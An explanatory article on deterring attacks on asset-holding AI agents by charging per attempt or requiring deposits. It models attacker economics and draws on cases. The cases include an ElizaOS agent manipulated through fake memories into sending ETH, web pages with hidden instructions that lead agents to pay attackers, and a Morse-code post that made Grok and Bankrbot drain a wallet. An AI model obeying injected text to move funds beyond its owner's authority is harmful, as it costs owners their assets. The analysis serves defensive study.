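# Charging for attempts to deter attacks on AI agents that guard assets

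## What it means to charge for attempts against an AI agent that holds assets

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Some agents can spend money, trade cryptocurrency or use their owner's accounts. Anyone who can send text to such an agent can try to persuade it to give up what it guards, and if messages are free, they can keep trying until one works. One proposed remedy is to charge for attempts. The sender either pays for each message or puts down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave, so many failed attempts become expensive.

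### How an agent comes to control money

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer can put it in charge of money by adding written instructions and a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it. *CDP Agentic Wallet*, a documentation page for the Base blockchain, lists tools for sending a dollar-backed token, trading one token for another and paying for online services. If the owner types a request to send ten dollars to an address, the agent sends it. The private key, the secret number that authorises transfers from the wallet, never enters the text that the model reads.

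Card payments have followed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. For now, the user approves each payment. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods.

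Hiding the key or the card number protects it from theft, but an attacker can still get the agent to send the money. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* using ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, where its job was to post and engage with replies. In one reply, someone asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to "my other account". The agent did so, first on a test network and then on the main network with real funds. Nobody had to steal the key, because the model called the transfer tool for someone who had no authority over the wallet.

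Prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. There is no sharp line between injection and plain persuasion, because a sob story, a false claim of authority and a disguised command all reach the model as text. The ElizaOS reply, for example, contained no technical trick.

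Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict the next fragment of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates the owner's instructions from a stranger's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query. Programmers can remove the cause of that attack by making the database treat input strictly as data. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach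 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

Partial defences stop some attacks. When Patlan and colleagues wrapped outside text in tags and told the model to treat anything inside them as untrusted data, their simple attack on X stopped working, but an attack through the agent's memory still succeeded. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, with false instructions above an ordinary question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message in its memory. When a different user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent retrieved the stored text and sent the money to the attacker's address.

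### Attempts and the ways to charge for them

An attempt is one message or session in which someone tries to make the agent release what it guards. With a fee per message, an attack spread over ten messages in one session costs ten times as much as a one-message attack, while with a fee per session they cost the same. The attempt price is whatever the attacker must give up for one attempt, whether a fee, computation or the expected loss of a deposit.

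A fee for attempts falls on everyone who writes to the agent, including customers with ordinary requests, because no operator can reliably identify attackers in advance. If software could identify them, the operator could refuse their messages instead of charging for them.

The simplest charge is a flat, nonrefundable fee that the sender pays before the agent reads each message. Tools for collecting such fees already exist. Base's documentation includes a sample request for setting up a service that charges other agents $0.01 per use through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay one another. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that, according to the exchange Coinbase, the protocol had handled more than 50 million transactions. Those fees are meant to sell data and services, and a charge of one cent per message would do little to deter someone trying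 to empty a wallet.

An escalating fee is also paid in advance, but it rises with each attempt, so the operator has to decide whose messages to count. If each account has its own count, an attacker can reset the fee by opening a new account. A single count for all users prevents this, but an honest newcomer then pays more because of other people's earlier messages. Freysa, a 2024 game in which players paid for the chance to talk an agent out of its prize money, charged $10 for the first message and 0.78% more for each one after it, up to $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). At that rate, the fee doubles about every 89 messages.

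With a deposit, or stake, the sender instead locks up money before the attempt, gets it back if a judge (a person or a program) finds the attempt honest, and forfeits it otherwise. Honest users lose only the use of their money for a while, plus any deposits the judge takes by mistake. An attacker's average cost depends on how often the judge detects attacks. If the judge catches 30% of them, a $100 deposit costs the attacker $30 per attempt on average, while an attack the judge never recognises costs almost nothing.

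The operator can burn the money from fees and forfeited deposits, keep it, or add it to the asset that the agent guards. Burning cryptocurrency means destroying the tokens so that nobody has them. A failed attacker loses the same amount whether the operator burns or keeps the fee, but an operator who keeps the fees recovers part of any later loss. Adding them to the asset creates a fee-funded prize, which partly offsets the charge's deterrent effect. Freysa's operators put 70% of every fee into the pot, so a player who paid $10 and failed made the prize $7 larger for the next player.

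### What a defender can change

Whether an attack is worth making depends on three quantities: the success probability, p, which is the chance that the next attempt works; the value within reach, V, which is what a successful attempt would yield; and the attempt price, c, which is the cost of trying. A charge raises c. The success probability differs between attackers and can change as they learn from failure. An attacker gains pV − c per attempt on average, so someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance at $10,000 comes out ahead on average only if each message costs less than $10.

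Most security work on agents tries to lower p. Developers train models to prioritize their operator's instructions. They also mark outside text as data and watch for signs of an attack in progress. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their method, so failed tool calls can give an early warning.

Lowering V relies less on the model. PYMNTS reports that Coinbase's wallets let the owner cap what an agent can spend in a session and control the size of single transactions. These limits hold even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, which is why David C prefers safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgement. But limits can also make an agent less useful. Patlan and colleagues point out that a wallet tool that could only receive money and check balances would be much safer but close to useless for an owner who wants automated trading.

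Raising c is attractive because the operator doesn't have to improve the model or reduce the assets the agent holds. But raising c can also raise V. This happens when fees fund the prize, and it may happen when an operator who trusts the fee leaves more money with the agent. The fee also doesn't change p for any particular attacker, so someone with a reliable method can fool the agent as easily as before.

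### Deterring attacks, profiting from them and learning from them

Operators charge for attempts, or build contests around them, for conflicting reasons. An operator who wants deterrence hopes nobody will attack. The ideal deterrent fee brings in nothing from attackers, because the price keeps them away.

An operator who wants revenue needs people to attack the agent. The best fee for that operator is the one that brings in the most money across all attempts, which may be well below the fee that would deter attackers. The operator also has a reason to make the agent look beatable and to advertise the size of the prize, both of which a defender of real assets would avoid.

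Paying people to find weaknesses is different again. Software companies have long offered rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws. The sponsor wants many attempts by skilled people and a record of what they tried, and wants them to report a working method instead of using it. Any entry fee turns away researchers who would have tried for nothing. The reward has to be large enough to pay for honest work, but in a system meant to deter attacks, the same sum would be a reason to attack.

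A fee that serves one aim can defeat another. A month with few attempts is good for an operator who wants deterrence, but it brings little revenue to one who sells attempts and little information to one who is looking for flaws. A fee can also remove the early warnings that David C describes. If it drives off clumsy attackers, the operator no longer sees their failures and may first learn of a weakness from the attack that exploits it.

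### Attackers who never pay

A charge applies only to people who use the channel that imposes it. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it while doing its job, so they send the agent nothing and aren't charged.

In 2026, the security company Zscaler found criminals trying this. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, which Mascellino (2026) covered on 6 July in a news report of the same title. The first used a website posing as documentation for a Python library. The attackers packed the page with keywords so it would rank high in searches for common programming errors. They placed instructions off-screen, where a human visitor would not see them but an agent reading the page's code would, and repeated the message in metadata that search engines use. An agent trying to fix an error would read that it needed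 a $3 developer licence, and would receive a fake key if it paid by card or sent about 0.0012 ETH to the attackers' wallet.

To see whether this could work, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence about the newest models, and an agent with a spending limit or an approval step might have done better. There is also no confirmed victim. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that the attackers' wallet had received payments, but not in the amount the page requested. The second campaign used hidden text to pass off a copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, as the real site, and didn't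 ask for money. Two of the 26 models accepted the copy when they didn't have the real address to compare it with.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attackers in the first campaign deliberately chose amounts small enough to stay within typical agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. A cap on V protects each owner well, but an attacker can still take a few dollars from each of many agents. The attackers pay once to build the page and push it up the search results, and each additional agent that visits is another attempt at almost no cost. A fee per message to the agent would not have affected these attackers.

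Free public channels have already led to larger losses. In May 2026 someone posted a Morse code message on X, at no charge, aimed at Grok, the site's chatbot. Grok's public reply reportedly translated the message into plain English and tagged Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency transactions. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which reconstructs the event from accounts of the since-deleted post. Bankrbot transferred 3 billion tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000 by the figures in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

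Some attacks do not need a planted message. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports research by the firm Manifold Security in which one browser extension forged a user's click to make another extension, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, read the user's email and documents.

A charge can therefore protect an asset only if the paid channel is the only way to influence the agent while it can move that asset. A closed game can meet this condition, but an agent that browses the web, reads its owner's email and remembers conversations from several services can't easily meet it unless its designers remove the transfer tool whenever it handles unpaid text. David C recommends a rule of this kind, under which a model that processes information from a party has only that party's privileges.

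### What would count as deterrence

The most visible sign that a charge works is a fall in the number of attempts. A fall in breaches, or successful attempts, matters more. The defender's expected loss, which also depends on how much the attacker takes in each breach, matters most. A charge can improve one of these measures while worsening another.

Suppose an agent guards $10,000 and messages are free. Over a month it receives 1,000 attempts from casual attackers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and five from skilled attackers, each with a 1 in 20 chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9999^1000 × 0.95^5), or about 30%, and the expected loss is about $3,000. Now the operator charges $10 per message. The casual attackers leave because an attempt is worth only $1 to them on average, but the skilled attackers stay because theirs is worth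 $500. Attempts fall by more than 99%, but the breach probability falls only to about 23%. If the drop in attempts reassures the operator, who then lets the balance grow to $15,000, the expected loss rises to about $3,400. The fees bring in at most $50, which does not cover the increase.

An attacker who gives up on the paid channel may also move to a web page or an email, and the resulting drop in paid messages would look like a success. Counting attempts elsewhere is hard. Google searched a large public archive of web pages for injected instructions and got an overwhelming number of false alarms, many of them from research papers and security articles that discuss prompt injection. It left social media, the channel of the Grok attack, for a separate study. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers, who saw few advanced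 attacks and inferred that attackers were not yet using the published methods at scale. Because such attacks were already rare, a small number of attacks on an agent that charges is poor evidence that the charge deterred attackers. A convincing test would compare similar agents with and without a charge, guarding the same value over the same period, and would count losses through every channel.

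## Theory: one attacker deciding whether to try again

Suppose a single attacker pays c per attempt, and each attempt has probability p of winning an asset worth V. The attacker wants only money, has no rivals for the asset and can stop at any time. A defender who knows how this attacker decides whether to try again can work out which charges would stop them, and after how many attempts.

### The break-even rule

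An attempt gains the attacker pV − c on average, so it is worth making if p is greater than c/V, the break-even probability. With a fee of $10 and an asset worth $50,000, the break-even probability is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. An attacker with a 1% chance of success would gain $500 per attempt on average before the fee, so only a fee above $500 would keep them away.

Suppose the first attempt fails. The attacker can't recover the fee by stopping, so the fee already paid doesn't affect whether to try again. If p, V and c haven't changed, the second attempt is worth as much as the first was. With a constant p, a flat fee therefore either deters the attacker from making the first attempt or doesn't deter them at all. An attacker who starts will continue until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. In the example, that is 100 attempts and $1,000 in fees for a $50,000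 asset.

The same rule appears as a special case in the economics of search. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) considers a searcher who pays to open closed boxes and keeps the best reward found. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. For a box that costs c to open, holds a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, the reservation price is R − c/p, which is positive exactly when pR exceeds c. If all the boxes are identical and this price is positive, the searcher keeps opening them until one holds a reward.

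When the boxes differ but hold the same prize, Weitzman showed that the searcher should start with the box that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. An attacker with several methods would use the most promising one first, and p would fall as they worked down the list. Suppose their five methods have success chances of 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and the agent guards $50,000 and charges a flat $400 per attempt. The break-even probability is 0.8%, so the attacker gives up if the first three methods fail. The chance that one of the three works is about 8%. A flat fee can therefore stop an attacker partway, but only because their chances fall with each method.

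A fee can also stop an attacker who runs out of money. An attacker who can afford k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of language models that solve CAPTCHAs, uses this model of independent attempts to estimate the cost per solved puzzle. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures attacks on AI agents by the probability of success within a set number of strategies and turns. With $1,000 to spend and a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of success if attempts cost $10 and a 10% chance if they cost $100. Both fees are far below the $500 needed to deter a richer attacker.

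All of this assumes that the attacker avoids bets that lose money on average. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) makes this assumption about thieves who break into computer systems, and excludes terrorists, who have other motives. The assumption may also fail when the attacker is an AI agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of agents that could steal from and attack one another, and were penalised when other agents reported and proved their crimes. In one of its studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The evidence is thin, because every agent used a Grok model, the main offender's behaviour began with a prompt, and the researchers had designed the enforcement system they were testing.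 Still, an automated attacker may not weigh a fee against its chances of success unless its owner has set it up to do so, though it will stop when its budget runs out.

### Fees that rise with each attempt

If the fee starts at c0 and grows by a fraction r each time, the nth attempt costs c0(1 + r)^(n−1). The attacker continues as long as this is less than pV. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the point at which they stop:

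n ≈ 1 + ln(pV/c0) / ln(1 + r)

The attacker only has to consider the next attempt. Once the fee for that attempt exceeds pV, every later fee will too, so the attacker has no reason to continue. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on deciding when to stop, shows more generally that stopping now is optimal if it beats taking one more step and then stopping, and if this will remain true whatever happens next. The chapter proves this for problems with a limited number of steps and extends it to unlimited ones under some technical conditions.

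Suppose V = $50,000, p = 1% and the first attempt costs $10. If the fee rises 0.78% per message, as Freysa's did, the attacker can make 504 attempts before the fee passes pV = $500, and the chance that at least one works is about 99%. If the fee doubles after each attempt, the sixth costs $320 and the seventh would cost $640, so the attacker stops after six and has about a 6% chance of succeeding.

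Someone who failed all 504 times at the slower rate would have paid about $63,000, more than the asset is worth. The attack can still be worthwhile, because most attackers would succeed long before then and would pay only about $3,000 on average. A defender who compares the sum of all the fees on the schedule with V will overestimate the protection.

When p is small, the probability of a breach is close to 1 − e^(−np), where n is the number of attempts the attacker can afford. The product np is about 5 in the slow schedule and 0.06 in the doubling one. The table gives some rates in between for the same attacker and asset. It also shows what an honest user would pay for a conversation of 20 messages.

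| Increase per message | Attempts the attacker makes | Breach probability | Honest user's cost for 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 504 | 99% | $216 |
| 5% | 81 | 56% | $331 |
| 10% | 42 | 34% | $573 |
| 25% | 18 | 17% | $3,429 |
| 100% | 6 | 6% | $10,485,750 |

The starting fee matters much less than the rate of increase. Raising it from $10 to $20 at the 0.78% rate removes 89 attempts, which leaves 415 and a breach probability of 98%. For the same reason, a steep schedule copes well with errors in the estimate of V: if the asset turns out to be worth twice as much, an attacker facing a doubling fee gains one extra attempt. (If failed attempts add to the prize, V rises along with the fee and the attacker stops later than the formula predicts.)

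A ceiling on the fee, such as Freysa's $4,500, can remove the stopping point. If the asset is worth $50,000, the fee never gets high enough to deter an attacker whose chance of success on each attempt is above 9%.

The main difficulty with charging is that a fee high enough to deter an attacker can also drive away honest users, as the last column of the table shows. Let w be what an ordinary message is worth to an honest user. A flat fee deters the attacker and keeps that user only if it lies between pV and w, which requires w to be greater than pV. If the agent guards $50,000 and an ordinary message is worth $5, p must be below 0.01%. An escalating fee helps when honest users send fewer messages than attackers. But a schedule that stops an attacker after six messages also stops a customer who needs ten to explain a problem, because the tenth message costs $5,120.

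### Learning from failed attempts

People who fail usually learn something, which can raise or lower p. The retry formula in *COGNITION* applies only to attackers who do not adapt. *COGNITION* also reports a separate experiment in which the solver could remember its earlier tries and whether they had passed.

Consider first an attacker who doesn't know whether the agent can be broken at all. They put the chance at 50%. If it can, each attempt has a 2% chance of working, and if it can't, none ever will. The first attempt therefore has a 1% chance, as before. Each failure is slight evidence that the agent is unbreakable. If q is the initial belief that it can be broken and s the chance per attempt if so, Bayes' rule gives the belief after n failures:

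q(1 − s)^n / (q(1 − s)^n + 1 − q)

After 20 failures, the attacker's belief has dropped from 50% to 40%, and after 100 it is about 12%. Their p falls in proportion.

At a flat fee of $400, the first attempt is worth making because its expected payoff is 1% of $50,000, or $500. After 21 failures, p has dropped below the break-even probability of 0.8% and the attacker quits. At $100 they would quit after 109 failures, and at $10 after 228. If the agent can be broken, the chance that they break it before quitting is 35% at $400, 89% at $100 and 99% at $10. So a fee too low to prevent the first attempt can still prevent most of the later ones, provided the attacker started out unsure whether the agent could be broken.

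Here too, the attacker only needs to look one attempt ahead, because each further failure can only lower p. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has a similar example about proofreading. Each reading catches, on average, a fixed share of the remaining misprints, so the expected number caught shrinks by the same factor every time. The proofreader should stop once the misprints the next reading is expected to catch are worth less than the reading costs.

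An attacker has more reason to persist if a working method would pay more than once, for example because the owner keeps refilling the wallet. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models people who choose between a safe income and a risky option that either pays out repeatedly at random times or never pays at all. The longer they try the risky option without a payout, the more pessimistic they become. Suppose a good risky option pays four times the safe income on average. Someone who cares only about immediate income should quit when their belief that the option is good drops below 25%. Someone who also counts later payouts should hold on for longer. If the average wait for a payout from a good option equals the time scale on which the person discounts the future, the paper's formula puts the cut-off for someone acting alone at about 14%. A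 defender who counts only the first theft in V will therefore underestimate how long attackers will persist.

Other attackers improve by seeing which requests the agent refuses, how it explains its refusals and which tools it mentions. Suppose an attacker knows that the first ten messages can't succeed, but that the replies will reveal enough to give every later message a 2% chance. At $500 per message, the ten probes cost $5,000. Each later message is worth $1,000 on average before the fee, so the attacker can then expect to gain $25,000 by continuing until one works. The whole plan earns $20,000 on average, although an attacker who considered only the next message would never start. A flat fee would have to exceed about $833 per message to make the plan unprofitable.

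*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* confirms that looking only one step ahead can wrongly favour stopping, because a longer plan may still be worthwhile. When one-step reasoning favours continuing, continuing is right. In one of the chapter's examples, looking one or two observations ahead favours stopping at once, but considering a plan that may run to about 40 observations shows that the first is worth taking. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) applies similar reasoning to research spending. A funder can review a project at each stage using the latest information, so the decision to start it has to account for those later decisions. An attacker can likewise pay for a few probes without committing to the rest.

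Weitzman left this kind of learning out of his model and acknowledged that it could make the best strategy very complicated. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should first open a box whose contents reveal something about the others. An attacker would then start with the message whose reply is most informative, even if another message is more likely to work.

A steeply escalating fee is good protection against an attacker who has to probe. If the fee starts at $10 and doubles with each message, the ten probes cost $10,230, and the eleventh message costs $10,240 for a 2% chance worth $1,000. At the 0.78% rate, the eleventh message costs only $10.81. The operator can also make the probes less useful by having the agent give the same bare refusal every time, although honest users then don't find out why it turned them down.

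Published attacks suggest that this second kind of learning is common. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on language models that spread a harmful request over a series of harmless-looking turns, so that the early messages mainly set up the later ones. The attacker may also be able to learn without paying the agent's fee. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) developed attacks against a freely available model, using partial successes to guide the search, and many of them then worked unchanged on some commercial models. Those attacks were meant to obtain harmful text, not money, and the results varied greatly between developers. But an attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent's model pays only for computation while practising, and then approaches the real agent with a higher p. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues,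 2026) puts the average cost of finding a broadly effective method against one model's misuse safeguards at about $58, and found no such method for two other models.

### Opening new accounts

An escalating fee that counts each account separately works only if new accounts are expensive. Let a be the cost of opening one. An attacker who sends m messages from each account before abandoning it pays, per attempt,

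(a + the fees for the first m messages) / m

They will choose the m that makes this as small as possible, which means using an account until its next fee would exceed the average so far. (The formula ignores the small chance of succeeding before the account is used up.)

If an account costs 26 cents and the fee starts at $10 and doubles with each message, the attacker's best plan is to send one message from each account. Each attempt then costs a flat $10.26, and the breach probability for the attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt rises from 6% to near certainty. If an account costs $100, the attacker's best plan is to send three messages from each, at an average of about $57 per message. The operator would have to raise the cost of an account to about $2,300 to make fresh accounts unprofitable for this attacker.

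Accounts on real websites can be very cheap. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices for the text-message verification that many websites require of new users. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price, a working account would cost about $1.25 even if only 21% of attempts succeeded and the buyer paid for every failure. An agent that identifies users only by a cryptocurrency address is in a weaker position, because anyone can generate a new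 address for free.

The operator can raise a by checking identity documents or charging to open an account. Honest users pay the account charge only once, so a regular customer may find it easier to accept than a high fee per message. A newcomer with a single question won't find it easier, and most services couldn't charge $2,300 to open an account.

### One fee count for everyone

If all users share one message count, every message raises everyone's fee, so ordinary traffic alone can make the agent unaffordable. If the fee started at $10 and rose 0.78% with each message, an agent that handled 500 messages a day would be charging almost $490 per message by the end of its first day.

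Someone can also raise the price deliberately, perhaps to harm a competitor or out of malice. If the fee rises 0.78% with each message, raising it from $10 to $20 costs them about $1,300. If the fee doubles with each message, three messages costing $70 in total raise it to $80. A steeper schedule therefore reduces the number of attempts an attacker can afford, but also makes it cheaper to drive away everyone else. A failed attacker can drive customers away unintentionally, since after the six attempts in the earlier example, the next customer has to pay $640.

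One fix is to let the fee fall again over time, but an attacker can then wait for it to drop. Suppose the fee doubles with every message and halves every day, down to a minimum of $10. If no one else messages the agent, an attacker can send one message a day for $10 each, indefinitely. If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding within a year. This schedule slows the attacker down, which gives the owner time to notice, but it no longer limits the total number of attempts.

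### Caps on what an attacker can take

Because the rule compares pV with c, dividing V by ten deters an attacker as much as multiplying the fee by ten. If the agent can never release more than $500, an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth $5. At a $10 fee, an attacker who would have made hundreds of attempts on $50,000 now makes none, and honest users pay no more than before. The cap also limits the loss if someone attacks anyway, which no fee can do. But it inconveniences people with legitimate large transactions, who need another route, such as the owner's approval.

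A cap has to work even when the attacker has fooled the model. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested checks that run outside the model and inspect each transaction before the wallet signs it. In a small trial, Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each worked through ten wallet tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. The models rejected most of these instructions, but both proposed a deposit to a fake version of a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The outside checks blocked the deposit, as did a simple list of approved recipients. These checks restricted where the money could go and what a transaction could do, but a limit on transaction size can also run outside the model, where persuasive text has no effect on it.

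The relevant V is everything that a working method yields, which may be many times the cap on one transaction. With a cap of $500 a day, an attacker whose method goes unnoticed for three days takes $1,500. An attempt with a 1% chance is then worth $15, and the $10 fee no longer deters it. Schechter and Smith give a formula for a thief who can reuse a method until the defenders discover it:

value of the method = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) / chance that one use exposes it

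Suppose each use of a method has a 90% chance of yielding $500, the attacker has no realistic chance of being convicted, and one use in ten exposes the method. The method is then worth $4,500, and the fee would have to be about $45 to deter an attacker with a 1% chance of finding it. If better monitoring exposes the method on half of all uses, the method is worth $900 and a fee of about $9 is enough. The effect of a cap therefore depends on how quickly the owner notices a theft and fixes the weakness.

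A cap on what each agent can release deters attackers less when many owners run the same agent. Schechter and Smith point out that a thief counts the loot from every organisation with the same weakness, so an organisation can be a target even if breaking its system would cost more than the thief could take from it. If a method works on 100 agents that each release up to $500, finding it is worth nearly $50,000, even after paying a $10 fee to each agent. An attempt with a 1% chance of finding it is worth close to $500, about what it was worth before there was a cap. No single owner can correct this by lowering their own cap. Schechter and Smith recommend that victims share what they learn about attacks, so that others can fix the weakness before the thief reaches them.

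## Theory: several attackers competing for the same asset

An agent that anyone can message may have many attackers at once, but only one of them can take the asset. Each attacker has to allow for the chance that a rival takes it first. Economists study such situations as contests, usually among lobbyists, inventors or litigants. The relevant kind here is the all-pay contest, in which every participant pays and at most one wins the prize.

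### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model in 1980. In its simplest form, each participant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If attacker i spends x_i and all the attackers together spend X, then

chance that attacker i wins = x_i / X

An extra dollar from attacker i raises this chance by about (X − x_i)/X², which shrinks as i spends more. The attacker should keep spending until the value of one more dollar's effort, V(X − x_i)/X², has dropped to $1. Suppose n identical attackers all follow this rule, so that each spends x and X = nx. Solving for x gives

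x = V(n − 1)/n²

and total spending of V(n − 1)/n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no attacker can gain by changing their own spending while the others keep theirs the same.

If the asset is worth $100, two attackers spend $25 each and gain $25 each on average. Ten attackers spend only $9 each, but their total spending is $90 and each gains $1 on average. Economists call such a prize a rent, because winning it creates nothing new. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that competitors together spend trying to win it. It is 50% with two attackers and 90% with ten, and it approaches 100% as more join.

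Participants in real contests may spend less than the simple model predicts. Cornes and Hartley (2002) report in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that Tullock gave examples in which total spending seemed to fall well short of the prize. One possible reason is that extra spending loses its effect faster than the simple model assumes. If each participant's chance of winning depends on their share of x^r instead of x, where x is their spending and r is no greater than 1, then n participants competing for a prize worth V spend a total of rV(n − 1)/n. With r = 1/2, even a very large number of participants would together spend only about half the value of the prize.

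### The all-pay auction

In a Tullock contest, someone who spends a little still has a small chance against someone who spends a lot. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay their bids. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out the equilibria when each bidder knows how much the prize is worth to the others.

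If a bidder always bid the same amount, a rival could predict it and bid a cent more, so in equilibrium bidders choose their bids at random. If two bidders both value the prize at $100, each is equally likely to bid any amount between $0 and $100. Their bids total $100 on average, so dissipation is complete and neither bidder gains anything on average. The total exceeds $100 in half of these auctions, so overspending in a single auction does not show that anyone miscalculated.

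Suppose the prize is worth $100 to one bidder and $60 to the other. This gap can also represent a difference in skill, since a bidder who needs more effort for the same result is in the same position as one who values the prize less. The stronger bidder picks an amount between $0 and $60. The weaker bidder stays out 40% of the time (the difference in values divided by the higher value) and otherwise picks from the same range.

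Neither bidder can gain by changing strategy. If the weaker bidder bids any amount b up to $60, it wins with probability b/60 and gains 60 × b/60 − b = $0 on average. If the stronger bidder bids b, it wins with probability (40 + b)/100 and gains 100 × (40 + b)/100 − b = $40 on average. Each bidder does equally well with any bid in this range, and bidding more than $60 would only waste money. Together, the two spend just $48 on average.

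Baye and colleagues credit this result to Hillman and Riley (1989). In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley used differences in how much competitors value political favours to explain why few people compete for them and why they spend little relative to what the favours are worth. In practice, at least in professional darts, Brox and Goller (2024) found in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* that the weaker player's performance drops as the skill gap widens.

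### An asset that may stay where it is

Neither model includes the agent's defences. Cornes and Hartley (2001) note in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* that one of the players in Tullock's contest is certain to win once anybody spends anything. The same is true of the all-pay auction, so a lone attacker in either model could take the asset for a cent. In reality, every attacker may fail, leaving the asset with its owner.

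The simplest correction is to treat the guard as an extra competitor that spends nothing and has a fixed strength, R. The formulas become

chance that attacker i wins = x_i / (R + X)

breach probability = X / (R + X)

R is the total effort, in dollars, that gives the attackers a 50% chance of a breach. When their total effort X is small, the chance is close to X/R, so R plays the same role as c/p, the average cost of a breach when p is constant. But here each additional dollar of effort raises the chance by less than the one before. If R is $25, the first $25 gives the attackers a 50% chance of a breach, and the next $25 adds only 17 percentage points. The model therefore fits attackers who try their best ideas first.

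Economists developed this formula for other purposes. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, traces it to Loury's 1979 model of patent races and compares R to a gambling house that has some chance of keeping the prize. Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, used a set of basic axioms to derive formulas for contests that may have no winner, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) builds on that work. Some models of draws would be wrong for a guarded asset, because they make a tie more likely as the players' efforts become more equal, and two attackers trying equally hard does not make an agent any safer. Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, study contests with ties of this kind, and in their contests the organiser awards the prize even after a tie.

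If an asset is worth $100 and its guard has a strength of $25, a lone attacker who spends x gains 100x/(25 + x) − x on average. This gain is highest when x = √(100 × 25) − 25 = $25. At that spending, the breach probability is 50% and the attacker gains $25 on average.

With two attackers, each should spend until another dollar of effort adds $1 to its expected winnings. This means 100(25 + x)/(25 + 2x)² = 1, or x² = 468.75, so each spends about $21.65. Their total effort is $43.30, and the breach probability is 63%. The table extends the calculation to more attackers.

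| Attackers | Effort by each | Average gain for each | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $25.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $21.65 | $10.05 | 63% |
| 3 | $17.48 | $5.09 | 68% |
| 10 | $6.77 | $0.53 | 73% |
| Very many | close to $0 | close to $0 | close to 75% |

When more attackers compete, each spends less, but their total spending rises. Nti (1997), in *Comparative Statics of Contests and Rent-Seeking Games*, found the same pattern in a broader class of contests, with profit per player falling too. Jensen proved that total effort rises when another competitor joins or the prize becomes more valuable, even when the competitors differ, provided effort has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

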